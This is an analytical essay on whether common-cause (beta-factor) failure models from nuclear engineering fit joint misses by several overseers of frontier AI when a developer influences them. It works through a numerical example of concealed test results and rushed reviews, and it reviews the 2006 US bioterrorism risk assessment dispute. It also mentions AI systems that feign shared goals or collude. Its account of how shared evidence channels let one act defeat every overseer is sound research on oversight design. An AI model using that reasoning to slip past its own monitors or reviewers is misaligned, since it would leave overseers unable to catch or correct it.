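# Whether common-cause failure models fit AI oversight failures caused by strategic actors

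## Common-cause failure models and the overseers of AI

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards from one shared cause, such as a flood that disables both backup generators at a power station or a technician who miscalibrates every pressure sensor on a pipeline in the same way. Engineers have modelled such failures since the 1970s, first in nuclear power and later in process plants, machinery and spaceflight, because they limit how much safety backups add. The models are stochastic, meaning they treat failures as chance events whose rates do not depend on anyone's aims.

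Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also have several layers of oversight. An overseer is any body whose job is to catch a dangerous flaw in an AI system or in its developer's conduct. The developer's own safety team may test a model before release, an outside evaluator may test it again, a government institute may get early access to run its own tests, and a regulator may demand documents and impose penalties. A joint miss occurs when a flaw gets past every overseer that should have caught it.

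Unlike a generator's failure, an overseer's failure may benefit someone. A developer that wants to release an AI model can lobby its regulator, choose which test results to hand over, or give evaluators a week for work that needs a month. It is unclear whether a common-cause failure model built for floods and faulty maintenance still gives useful estimates in that setting, and the answer may vary by case.

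### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose that two overseers each miss one dangerous flaw in ten (the figures are invented). Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss for one flaw in a hundred. That step is valid only if the misses are independent, so that learning of the first overseer's miss leaves the second overseer's chance of missing at one in ten. The rule that holds in general is

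P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If both overseers work from the same test results, the second might miss half of the flaws that the first missed. Both would then miss one flaw in twenty, five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. Each overseer would still miss one flaw in ten, so auditing them separately would not reveal the problem.

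Safety layers can fail together quickly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the January 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. Anyone who had multiplied the mechanisms' separate failure rates beforehand would have greatly underestimated the chance of three failing.

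Engineers split a shared cause into two parts. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, calls the thing that goes wrong the root cause, and the property that exposes several items to it the coupling factor. Examples of coupling factors include the same design, maintenance staff, procedures and location. A similar list for overseers would include the same test results from the developer, the same release date, the same funder and the same small pool of specialists.

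### The beta-factor model

The most widely used way of putting a number on all this goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, a report written for the nuclear industry. The model starts from one safeguard and its failure rate, λ, which is the number of failures divided by the hours of operation. It then divides those failures into two groups. Some have causes peculiar to that safeguard. The rest come from a cause that defeats all the safeguards at once, and their share of the total is the beta factor, β. So

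shared rate = βλ, and independent rate = (1 − β)λ.

The consequences are easiest to see with two identical devices, either of which is enough to keep the plant safe. Staff test both at regular intervals of length τ, and a failure stays hidden until the next test. For the average chance that both devices are dead when somebody needs them, Rausand and Lundteigen give

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to overlap. The chance that one device has failed grows in proportion to the time since the last test, so the chance that both have failed grows with the square of that time. Averaging that square over the test interval produces the 3. The second term covers the shared cause. A single event is enough to disable both devices, so nothing is squared, and the failure stays undetected for half the interval on average.

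With a failure rate of five per million hours, which the slides use in one exercise, and a yearly test, the pair is unavailable about 0.06% of the time if β is zero. If β is 10%, meaning that one failure in ten has a shared cause, the figure rises to about 0.27%, and the shared term accounts for four fifths of it.

The same split works for overseers if one counts per flaw and not per hour. Where n similar overseers each miss a share q of flaws, the chance of a joint miss is roughly

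βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

Adding overseers quickly shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) makes the same point about hardware: redundancy cannot push the total probability of failure below the common-cause probability, and adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little.

Later models relax the assumption that a shared cause always makes every member of a group fail. The alpha-factor model assigns a separate fraction of failure events to each number of members that can fail together. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks hit the whole group at random times, and each member then fails independently with a fixed probability. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, identifies 20 distinct models in the beta-factor family and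 reports that the original model predicts well for pairs but underestimates the reliability of larger groups.

### Where the values come from

Analysts set beta mainly in two ways, by counting past failures or by scoring the design. The US nuclear industry counts past failures, using a database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and draws largely from reports by plant operators. An event qualifies only if two or more components in the same system fail or degrade within a limited period from a single shared cause, and the fault lies within the components themselves. Analysts then rate how badly each component was impaired, how close together the failures came and how sure they are that the cause was shared. An event in which three pumps clearly failed together counts as one full triple failure. If the pumps only degraded, the analysts may spread the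 event over several outcomes, for instance 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

The results are alpha factors, which are easy to mistake for betas. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give a general value of 0.02 for a pair, based on data from 1997 to 2015, and 0.005 for the loss of all three in a group of three. The 0.02 is a share of failure events. Out of 1,000 events in a pair, 20 disable both devices, and those 20 events account for 40 of the 1,020 individual device failures, so the corresponding beta is about 4%. The alpha factors for particular components can differ greatly from the general value. For the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, the alpha factor for a pair reaches 0.15 when extreme environmental conditions clog them, which makes sense, since the same debris reaches both.

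When there are few failure records, engineers estimate beta with a scoring sheet. Humphreys proposed one in 1987 with eight items, including separation, similarity, procedures and training. An expert grades each item from a to e, adds up the points and divides by 50,000. The worst grade on every item gives a beta of 0.30, and the best gives 0.001. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a 37-question checklist that gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for a safety system's logic unit, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and final elements, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen relay criticisms that many of the checklist's questions are ambiguous, that the scores have no stated basis, and that an operator who improves only one or two items may see no change in beta.

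The usual range is about 0.5% to 10%, and Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. These figures are for equipment, and nothing so far shows that they apply to committees, evaluators or ministries.

### Four assumptions

Common-cause failure models assume that the shared cause arises at a stable rate, which is only roughly true even for pumps and valves. Ma and Kvarfordt counted 32.8 shared-cause events a year in US plants between 1997 and 2001, and 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Analysts have coped by discarding old data. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how successive updates moved the starting year from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997, each time to leave out an earlier period with many more events. Moving the window works when the rate drifts over decades,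 but it would be of little help if the rate jumped in the month before a product launch.

*The cause does not respond to the safeguards or to the estimate.* The Idaho laboratory's glossary defines a shock as an event at a random point in time that acts on all the components simultaneously. Fitting a better screen to one water intake does not make debris drift towards the other. A strategic actor is a person or organisation that chooses its actions in view of what the overseers do and what it stands to gain, so the assumption fails by definition, although it may fail by a little or by a lot. People can also respond to the estimate. If a published study finds that a certain group of overseers hardly ever fails together, a government may become less vigilant, and a developer may learn which of them it most needs to win over.

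Common-cause failure models assume that past events are recorded without bias. The nuclear database comes closer to this than most. Two analysts review every event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience, and experts from outside the laboratory check them again. Ma and colleagues concede, though, that identifying and coding events still requires engineering judgement. The binomial failure rate model also requires its users to record shocks that caused no failures. Unbiased records are even harder to get for AI overseers, because a flaw they miss together is recorded only once someone discovers it another way, and the developer is often best placed to do so.

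The original beta-factor model assumes that safeguards are identical channels with the same failure rate. When the devices differ, engineers use an average rate, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the individual rates are of the same order of magnitude. AI overseers can be far from identical, as when an in-house team has full access to an AI model and a regulator reads a summary of its tests.

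### Four ways to act on overseers

A strategic actor can reach several overseers at once through at least four channels. Each puts different assumptions under strain.

Lobbying means trying to persuade lawmakers or officials to change, weaken or delay the rules under which overseers work. It is legal in most places and may give officials useful information. It fits poorly with the assumption of a stable rate, because lobbyists work hardest when a bill is moving. It also fits poorly with the assumption that the cause does not respond to safeguards, because lobbyists target whichever safeguard would be most restrictive. Lobbying may not affect every overseer, since an in-house safety team, for example, keeps its powers when a legislature drops a licensing scheme.

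Regulatory capture is the steady bending of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates. A regulator that has leaned the same way for twenty years is a fairly constant source of joint misses, so a beta estimated over those years might predict later ones rather well. The bigger problem is the failure record, since a captured regulator is also likely to write down fewer failures. If the capture deepens over time, the rate of joint misses also stops being stable.

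Selective disclosure means showing overseers only the evidence that favours the party under oversight. It does the most direct damage to the record of oversight failures, because the withheld evidence is what anyone would need to count misses. It also couples otherwise separate overseers, since an evaluator, an institute and a regulator may have different staff, methods and funders but all depend on what the developer sends them. The developer will choose what to withhold based on what it expects them to look for.

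Coordinated deadline pressure reduces the time available to several overseers at once, for example when a release date is fixed and every review must finish before it. It is hard to tell whether the pressure is deliberate. If a rival's launch forces the date, the pressure affects all the overseers without being aimed at them, and a stochastic model with a rate that varies over time may be adequate. If the developer allows less time when it expects bad findings, the pressure is a response to the safeguards.

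The beta-factor model can still be useful where people have motives. Maintenance crews have motives too, and the nuclear record is full of human error. The model's usefulness depends on whether those motives lead people to adapt when the safeguards change. A beta measured while everyone's incentives are stable can be accurate for years and then fail when someone uses it to redesign the oversight, because the redesign changes the developer's incentives.

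### How the question reached AI

The idea of layered protection, or defence in depth, came to frontier AI from older fields. Ee and colleagues (2023) recommended it to developers and policymakers, using nuclear power and cybersecurity as models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether the layers are independent. They give the example of ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten protections fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, so nine of the protections add nothing.

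Their own analysis covers seven alignment techniques, meaning methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and seven conditions under which such a technique might fail. For each pairing, they use the literature to argue whether the technique is vulnerable. Three techniques share almost all of their failure conditions: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three need relatively few resources and are closest to current practice. Two proposals that need more resources avoid many of these conditions. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if a system generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

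The paper covers techniques rather than institutions. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out safety evaluations and the wider social setting, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table gives verdicts of yes, no or unclear rather than probabilities, so it cannot be used to calculate a beta. Several of the seven conditions are relevant here because they involve somebody's aims: developers unwilling to pay for safety, AI systems that only pretend to share human goals, and AI systems that collude with one another. But the analysis treats each condition as either holding or not, and does not model an actor who examines the protections before deciding what to do.

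A reader of a news article about the paper objected to this in a forum reply, arguing that an intelligent adversary can make failures coincide that would not normally be correlated, so studying the normal correlations is beside the point. The article's author accepted the criticism. Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD (2025), reached a similar view the same month in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*. He argues that an adversary can probe every layer and attack each at its weakest point, and that one with enough skill can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. His example is a state-backed hacker with previously unknown software flaws to exploit, whom no number of consumer firewalls will stop. Against such an opponent, he would rather have one very strong layer.

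The forum objection goes too far, I think it is fair to say of any version that dismisses correlation altogether.

How much work an adversarial developer has to do still depends on how correlated the overseers' failures are. The developer can defeat all the overseers who share a source of evidence with one act of concealment, but has to deceive, persuade or hurry each of the others separately. An engineer's list of coupling factors is therefore also a list of weaknesses an adversary could exploit. OscarD grants that uncorrelated layers can be very useful even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack or makes the attack only modestly harder.

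Both arguments also concern a more dangerous opponent than the usual AI developer, namely a hostile state or an AI system more capable than its overseers. A developer rarely wants the flaw to do harm. It wants to release its product, earn revenue or face lighter regulation, and it may not know that the flaw exists. Its pressure on overseers is likely to be broad and only partly deliberate, somewhere between a natural hazard such as a flood and a deliberate attack such as hacking.

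Nobody appears to have published a beta factor for AI overseers. Estimating one would require a list of flaws that several overseers had a fair chance to catch, a record of which overseers missed each flaw, and a way to find the flaws they all missed. Without this data, any beta for overseers is an assumption, and a developer's deliberate actions may change its true value. Whether a probability can represent a deliberate choice is also disputed, most openly since the US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006.

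### Three questions for every case

Other fields have better records of cases in which safeguards failed together while someone stood to gain, and these cases allow a rough test of common-cause models. The first question about each case is what the data available beforehand, gaps included, would have predicted. Later data should be excluded because almost any disaster looks predictable from a record that includes it.

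The best evidence that joint misses responded to incentives comes from cases where what somebody stood to gain changed while the safeguards stayed the same, or where a change in the safeguards led somebody to alter course. A motive alone is weak evidence, because people with motives also make honest mistakes.

The last question is whether the stochastic models or their three main rivals would have predicted better. In an attacker–defender model, the defender places its defences, and the attacker observes them and picks its best response. In an inspection game, checking uses the inspector's resources, and the other party gains by breaking a rule undetected. Adversarial risk analysis is done from the viewpoint of a single decision-maker, who assigns probabilities to an opponent's choices by modelling the opponent's aims and knowledge. All three need estimates of what the parties want and know,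 which can be harder to get than failure counts. A game fitted after the event can explain nearly anything, so a fair comparison must limit both kinds of model to what people knew at the time.

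## A worked example with three overseers and a developer who can influence them

When real overseers miss the same problem, the record often has gaps and people dispute the motives. A constructed example avoids both difficulties, so it can show exactly where a beta factor goes wrong and where it holds up. The numbers for the overseers and the developer are illustrative, not estimates for any real organization.

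An in-house safety team, an outside evaluator and a regulator all review a developer's AI models. Each misses 10% of dangerous flaws. Beta is 0.1, so one miss in ten has a cause that defeats all three at once, such as an error in a benchmark they all use. If the misses were independent, a flaw would get past everyone with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The beta-factor model gives

βq + [(1 − β)q]³ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.0107,

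or about eleven flaws in a thousand, ten of them through the shared cause.

### Adding the developer

All three overseers rely on the developer's internal test results, and the developer can leave out the bad ones. Suppose this costs the developer $30 million, counting staff time, legal risk and possible damage to its reputation. Suppose also that the developer knows about every flaw, that concealment always works, and that the developer conceals a flaw whenever doing so is worth more than $30 million.

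The value of concealment varies from flaw to flaw. Most flaws are cheap to fix, while a few would hold up a major product. An exponential distribution has roughly this shape, with many small values and a long tail of large ones. If the mean gain is m, the share of flaws worth concealing at cost c is e^(−c/m). With a mean gain of 10, the developer acts in e⁻³, or 5%, of cases. In the other 95% the overseers work as before, so the joint miss rate is

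0.050 + 0.950 × 0.0107 = 0.060.

Now the market grows and the mean gain triples to 30. The overseers keep the same staff, methods and budgets. The developer acts in e⁻¹, or 37%, of cases, and the joint miss rate rises to

0.368 + 0.632 × 0.0107 = 0.375.

The fault in the benchmark arises by chance, while the concealment is strategic. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows that the best way to divide a limited defence budget differs between these two kinds of risk. At a mean gain of 10, about 60 flaws in a thousand get past all three overseers, and a perfect benchmark would stop at most ten of them.

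### Fitting the past and predicting a change

An analyst who knew nothing about the concealment could still fit a beta-factor model to the period when the mean gain was 10. Given a complete record, the analyst would find that each overseer missed 14.5% of flaws: the 5% that the developer concealed, plus a tenth of the rest. A beta of about 0.41 then reproduces the joint miss rate:

0.41 × 0.145 + (0.59 × 0.145)³ = 0.060.

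A beta of 0.41 is high but plausible. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on systems whose parts can fail simultaneously, uses 0.05 for a realistic scenario, 0.20 for poorly separated components and 0.50 for a stressed scenario. An engineer who saw 0.41 might recommend better separation without suspecting that anyone was hiding test results.

The fitted model predicts the effects of some changes correctly. If a fourth overseer joins and relies on the same test results, the model gives a joint miss rate of 0.059, which matches the true rate. But the model has no input for how much the developer stands to gain, so when the mean gain triples, it still gives 0.060, while the true rate is 0.375.

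New data on each overseer would only partly fix this. At a mean gain of 30, each overseer misses 43% of flaws. Combining that figure with the old beta gives a joint miss rate of 0.19, about half the true value. Beta would have to rise to 0.87 to produce the true value. In this example, beta therefore depends on the stakes and is not a fixed property of the three overseers.

Economists have long warned against using a relationship estimated under one policy to forecast the effects of another, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. This effect has been measured in US mortgage default models from before the 2008 crisis. Mistakes about physical hazards are easier to correct because the hazards don't adapt to new protection. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium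 into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. The accident led to a new scenario and better protection.

### What the records would show

The records are unlikely to be complete. Suppose that all ordinary joint misses are eventually discovered, because nobody hides them, but only one in five concealed joint misses is. Out of 1,000 flaws, 50 get past the overseers through concealment and 10 through ordinary failures. The records would then contain 10 of the concealed misses and all 10 ordinary ones, giving a joint miss rate of 0.020 when the true rate is 0.060. An analyst who fitted a beta to these records would get about 0.19, a value they might expect from mildly careless engineering.

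Research on corporate fraud has measured this kind of gap. Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US public companies, collapsed after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron. Its former clients had to find new auditors, who had strong incentives to uncover old frauds, and journalists and short sellers were looking too. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares how often existing frauds emerged at these companies and at companies with other auditors, and estimates that only a third of frauds come to light in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The true share could be lower, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. The frauds are alleged, since the companies settled out of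 court.

Dyck and colleagues correct the recorded rate by dividing it by the probability that a fraud comes to light. The same correction works in the example at a mean gain of 10, where a third of joint misses reach the records and dividing the recorded rate of 0.020 by a third gives the true rate of 0.060. At a mean gain of 30, the recorded rate is 0.080, and dividing by a third gives 0.24, well below the true rate of 0.375. Concealed misses now make up nearly all the joint misses, so the share that comes to light has dropped to about a fifth. A correction factor measured when the mean gain is low becomes inaccurate when the gain rises, for the same reason that beta does.

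Another approach is to include the hidden cases in the model from the start. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) does this with data from more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its models estimate how often plants broke the rules, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and for some inspectors detecting more than others.

A low recorded miss rate can also lead to a higher true rate. Suppose legislators see the recorded rate of 0.020 and cut the overseers' budgets, so that concealment now costs the developer 15. With the mean gain still at 10, the true joint miss rate rises to 0.231. The recorded rate is 0.053, which is lower than the true rate before the cuts.

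Machine-learning researchers call such feedback performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a credit model that leads customers to change their finances to get a better score. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds changes that would have happened anyway, such as policy changes and market forces, and weights each source of change by how much it matters. A model of AI overseers would need both kinds of change, because a growing market raises the developer's gain regardless of the estimate, and the budget cut is a response to the estimate.

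### An upper bound on joint misses

The chance that all the overseers miss a flaw can't exceed the lowest of their individual miss rates, however strongly their failures are correlated, because any flaw they all miss is one that the best overseer misses. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves this for layers of detectors that guard generative AI against misuse. The bound doesn't assume independence, so it looks like a safe fallback for anyone who distrusts their estimate of beta. With three miss rates of 10%, the joint miss rate should never exceed 10%.

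In the example it reaches 0.375. The theorem still holds, but it applies to the miss rates at the time of the joint misses, and the 10% figures date from before the developer began to influence anyone. The current rates are 14.5% at a mean gain of 10 and 43% at a mean gain of 30, and the joint miss rate is lower in both cases.

The outdated bound would give little warning, because the joint miss rate is only 0.060 at a mean gain of 10 and doesn't pass 0.10 until the mean gain exceeds about 12.5. Testing the overseers more often might not help. If someone plants flaws in a test model to see how many each overseer finds, the developer has nothing to gain by hiding them, so the test result will stay at 10%.

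### What redundancy still does

Adding overseers who rely on the same test results barely helps, but giving the overseers separate sources of evidence helps a great deal. Suppose the evaluator runs its own tests, the regulator interviews staff in private and the in-house team reports directly to the board. The developer now has to defeat each one through a different channel, which costs 30 per overseer and 90 in total.

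| Channels | Total cost | Mean gain | Developer acts in | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 30 | 10 | 5% of cases | 0.060 |
| One shared | 30 | 30 | 37% of cases | 0.375 |
| Three separate | 90 | 10 | 0.01% of cases | 0.011 |
| Three separate | 90 | 30 | 5% of cases | 0.060 |

Only the ratio of cost to mean gain matters in this set-up, so three channels protect against stakes three times as high. At a mean gain of 90, the joint miss rate would return to 0.375. Defeating only two overseers would not be worth the cost, because the third would still catch 90% of the flaws.

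However, the costs may not add up, because one law firm could put pressure on both the evaluator and the regulator, and a misleading report written for one overseer could be reused for another. If influencing the first overseer costs 30 and influencing the other two costs 10 each, the total is 50. The joint miss rate is then 0.017 at a mean gain of 10 and 0.198 at a mean gain of 30. The theory of bribing several supervisors deals with how such costs combine, and it is also relevant to the forged safety certificates in South Korean nuclear plants.

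A developer may also switch channels. In the case with a single shared channel and a mean gain of 10, suppose a new rule sends all internal test results to the overseers automatically. Rerunning the calculation without concealment gives a joint miss rate of 0.011. But if the developer can also rush all three reviews at a cost of 35, it will do that instead in 3% of cases. The joint miss rate then falls only to 0.041, so the reform achieves about two fifths of the expected improvement.

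Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009) warn in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* that this error is general. They say that rerunning a risk analysis with an improved defence but the same threat will usually overestimate the benefit significantly. In their example, installing equipment to sterilise anthrax in every US post office might only have led attackers to use a private courier.

*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) examines where a defender with a fixed budget should add protection when the attacker sees the defences before choosing a plan. The attacker targets one safeguard at a time, and each attempt can fail. If every safeguard has to fail and all attempts cost the same, the attacker's cheapest plan starts with the safeguard most likely to hold, because failing there saves the cost of attacking the others. The defender should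 therefore strengthen the most robust safeguard first, until the attacker would rather start elsewhere. For overseers, this would mean making the most independent one harder to influence before strengthening the weakest.

That advice may not apply to selective disclosure. In the model, attempts succeed or fail independently, and protection raises the attacker's costs without lowering the chance of success. Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that the cost assumption fits poorly for attacks that cost almost nothing. Leaving a bad result out of a report may be such an attack.

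### When beta is too pessimistic

A fitted beta can also overstate the risk. If a reform closes the developer's only channel and leaves no substitute, the joint miss rate drops to 0.011. An analyst who kept the fitted model would still predict 0.060, or 0.041 after remeasuring the individual miss rates. Engineers who drop old years from the nuclear database are correcting for the same problem, but they have to wait for new data to accumulate.

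Overseers with different strengths may fail together less often than independent overseers would. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) reviews research on programs that separate teams write for the same task. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, pairs of such programs failed together far more often than independence would imply. Researchers later used models to explain why this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and every team tends to fail on the hard ones. But if the teams use different methods, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for another, and their failures can be negatively correlated.

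The three overseers can illustrate both outcomes. This calculation leaves out the developer's influence and the faulty benchmark, and assumes that flaws come in three equally common kinds. Each overseer misses 26% of one kind and 2% of the other two, which averages 10%. If all three are weak on the same kind, the joint miss rate is about 0.006, six times the 0.001 expected under independence. If each is weak on a different kind, the rate is about 0.0001, a tenth of the rate under independence. The beta-factor model cannot represent the second arrangement, because the lowest joint miss rate it can give, at a beta of zero, is 0.001.

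Salako and Strigini also question the common advice to keep teams strictly isolated. Communication can spread one team's mistake to another, but it can also remove errors that would have affected every team, so some contact may be better than none. Overseers who compare notes on a faulty benchmark could likewise spread a mistake or catch one they would all have made.

Rewards can lead overseers to look for what others miss. The auditors who took over Andersen's clients had good reason to look for problems Andersen had missed, and so would an evaluator who earns credit for catching what others overlooked. If such an evaluator caught half the flaws that the other two miss because of the faulty benchmark, the rate of joint misses from that shared cause would fall from 0.010 to 0.005. The beta-factor model can't represent this improvement because it assumes that a shared cause always makes every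 overseer fail.

Oversight may also reduce the number of flaws. A joint miss rate does not capture this effect, because it is the share of existing flaws that all the overseers miss. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US nuclear regulation, found that reactors that spent 1% longer under review for an operating licence had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month once running. This association held under many controls, but the longer reviews may not have caused the difference.

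The benefit of deterrence depends on which flaws the developer fixes. Suppose the prospect of three reviews leads it to fix 300 of every 1,000 flaws beforehand, at a mean gain of 10. If it fixes all kinds of flaws equally, the number that get past all three overseers falls from 60 to 42. If it fixes only easy ones, the 50 flaws worth concealing remain, and the number falls only to 57. The joint miss rate then rises from 0.060 to 0.081 (57 of the remaining 700), although fewer flaws get through.

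### Repairs within probability modelling

Analysts can fix much of this without giving up probability. The simplest repair is to treat deliberate influence as a separate event with its own probability, p, and keep beta for ordinary shared causes:

P(joint miss) = p + (1 − p) × (βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ).

This keeps the analyst from hiding the developer's choices inside beta, where they look like an engineering problem. But with a fixed p, the formula only describes the past more clearly, because p goes out of date just as a fitted beta does. To predict the effect of a change, the analyst has to make p depend on the developer's gain and cost, as e^(−c/m) does in the example.

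The assumption that the developer always acts once the gain exceeds the cost could also be relaxed, since people do not always take the most profitable option and may misjudge which one it is. In a chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, Guikema describes a terrorism model in which the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected value to the attacker.

A further repair drops the assumption that influence always works and makes the chance of success rise with effort. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, model an attacker who wants to send false commands to an electric motor. Three encrypted channels carry the signals, and the motor follows the majority, so the attacker needs to break two. The attacker guesses keys at random. Let τ be the effort spent, as a fraction of the effort needed to try every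 possible key once. The chance of success is τ if all the channels share one key and about τ²/2 if they have different keys. Effort that gives a 20% chance against a shared key therefore gives only about a 2% chance against separate keys.

For three overseers who must all fail, the corresponding formula is about τ³/6, and the same effort gives about 0.13%. The τ is cubed because three separate attempts must all succeed. We divide by 6 because the attacker must split a single pool of effort among the channels. A flood, by contrast, can hit every channel at full strength.

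Gashi and colleagues also found that separating weak channels adds little protection. An attacker who wants at least an even chance of success needs only 1.7 to 2 times as much effort to find two keys as to find one. Similarly, three evaluators who are each easy to mislead would offer little more protection than one. The calculation assumes that finding one key reveals nothing about the next, but a developer who learns how to satisfy one evaluator has probably learned something about the others. It also doesn't cover whether anyone will attack, which Gashi and colleagues say must be judged from intelligence about the attackers. In the overseer example, that depends on how the developer's gain compares with the cost.

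The last repair is to state a floor, the joint miss rate that remains however many overseers are added. Eslamimehr derives for AI safeguards the same limit on redundancy that Jones described for hardware, and adds that making the existing layers more accurate doesn't get below it either. Only making the common cause rarer lowers the floor. In the example, the floor at a mean gain of 10 is 0.059, with 0.050 from concealment and 0.009 from the faulty benchmark. At a mean gain of 30 it is 0.374. A government that wanted a joint miss rate below 1% couldn't reach it by adding overseers if they all relied on the developer's test results.

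All these repairs need numbers that are hard to get. With the cost at 30, a mean gain of 8 gives a joint miss rate of 0.034 and a mean gain of 15 gives 0.145, and outsiders' estimates of the developer's gain could easily differ by that much. The shape of the distribution of gains also matters. If concealment were worth exactly 10 for every flaw, the developer would never pay 30 for it, and the joint miss rate would stay at 0.011. Gashi and colleagues regard inferring reasonable values for such inputs as the most important research problem in security assessment.

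## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment and the dispute over modelling deliberate acts

To include a developer's choices in a failure model, the modeller has to assign probabilities to them. US officials faced the same problem with terrorists' choices. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced one that ranked 28 agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, by the deaths they might cause. That August, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, convened a committee to review the method. The committee's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), started a dispute that was still going on in 2011.

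### How the department ranked 28 agents

The assessment used an event tree, a diagram in which each step of a possible attack branches into several outcomes, each with a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the chance of that scenario, and multiplying that chance by the expected deaths gives the scenario's contribution to the risk. The department took the technique from nuclear reactor safety, the field that also produced the beta-factor model.

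The tree had 17 stages, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. Experts supplied probabilities for how often terrorists would start an attack, which of eight kinds of target they would pick, which agent they would use, and how they would obtain, produce and spread it. Because the experts were unsure, analysts recorded a range for each probability, drew from the ranges 500 times for each agent and solved the tree each time. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a toll of tens of thousands or more.

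Five of the stages gave the authorities a chance to stop or detect the plot, so they resemble a series of overseers. In the tree, neither the chance of stopping the terrorists during production nor the chance of stopping them during the attack depended on the agent and target they had chosen. If some agents are harder to detect at every stage, terrorists have a reason to choose them, and the tree could not fully represent that.

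The department then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the results added up to one. This shows which agents account for most of the risk but not how large the risk is. The committee gave a hypothetical example in which cheap detectors and fast quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two thirds, yet the normalised results stayed the same.

### The committee's verdict and the department's reply

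The committee objected most to the use of the probabilities of terrorists' decisions as inputs. It wanted those probabilities calculated from an analysis of the terrorists' goals and what they could see. In the department's model, a discovery that made one biological agent far deadlier would raise the estimated deaths but would not change the probability that terrorists would choose it.

The committee also found mathematical errors. If each further attack has a 90% chance of evading interdiction, the expected number of attacks, counting the first, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. The committee thought even the right formula would be of little use, because all the other probabilities would change after a first attack. It concluded that the assessment "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until the department had corrected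 the faults. It still considered probability suited to the task, and it recommended using models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees.

In a technical review of the draft report, DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. One committee member had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could combine all of that into a single figure. The department acknowledged one mathematical error but said it cancelled out when the results were normalised. It also said that the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report, and that a simpler scoring exercise had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. Agreement between the two methods is not evidence that either is accurate.

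The reply about terrorists' aims is stronger than the committee allowed, because an analyst who expects terrorists to prefer the deadliest agent can build that into a probability. But that probability holds only for the defences the analyst assumed, and the department wanted to use the ranking to decide how to change those defences. The experts would have had to give a new set of probabilities for every defence under consideration. A beta factor fitted to one set of incentives likewise holds only for those incentives.

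With its reply the department enclosed a note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled other specialists and found that opinion was divided. In 2010 the two men took up the argument again in the journal *Risk Analysis*, with three co-authors, one of whom had managed the assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote them as seeing "no fundamental difference" between judging probabilities for terrorists and judging them for natural or engineered systems. Ezell and colleagues considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and they worked with the formula

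risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence.

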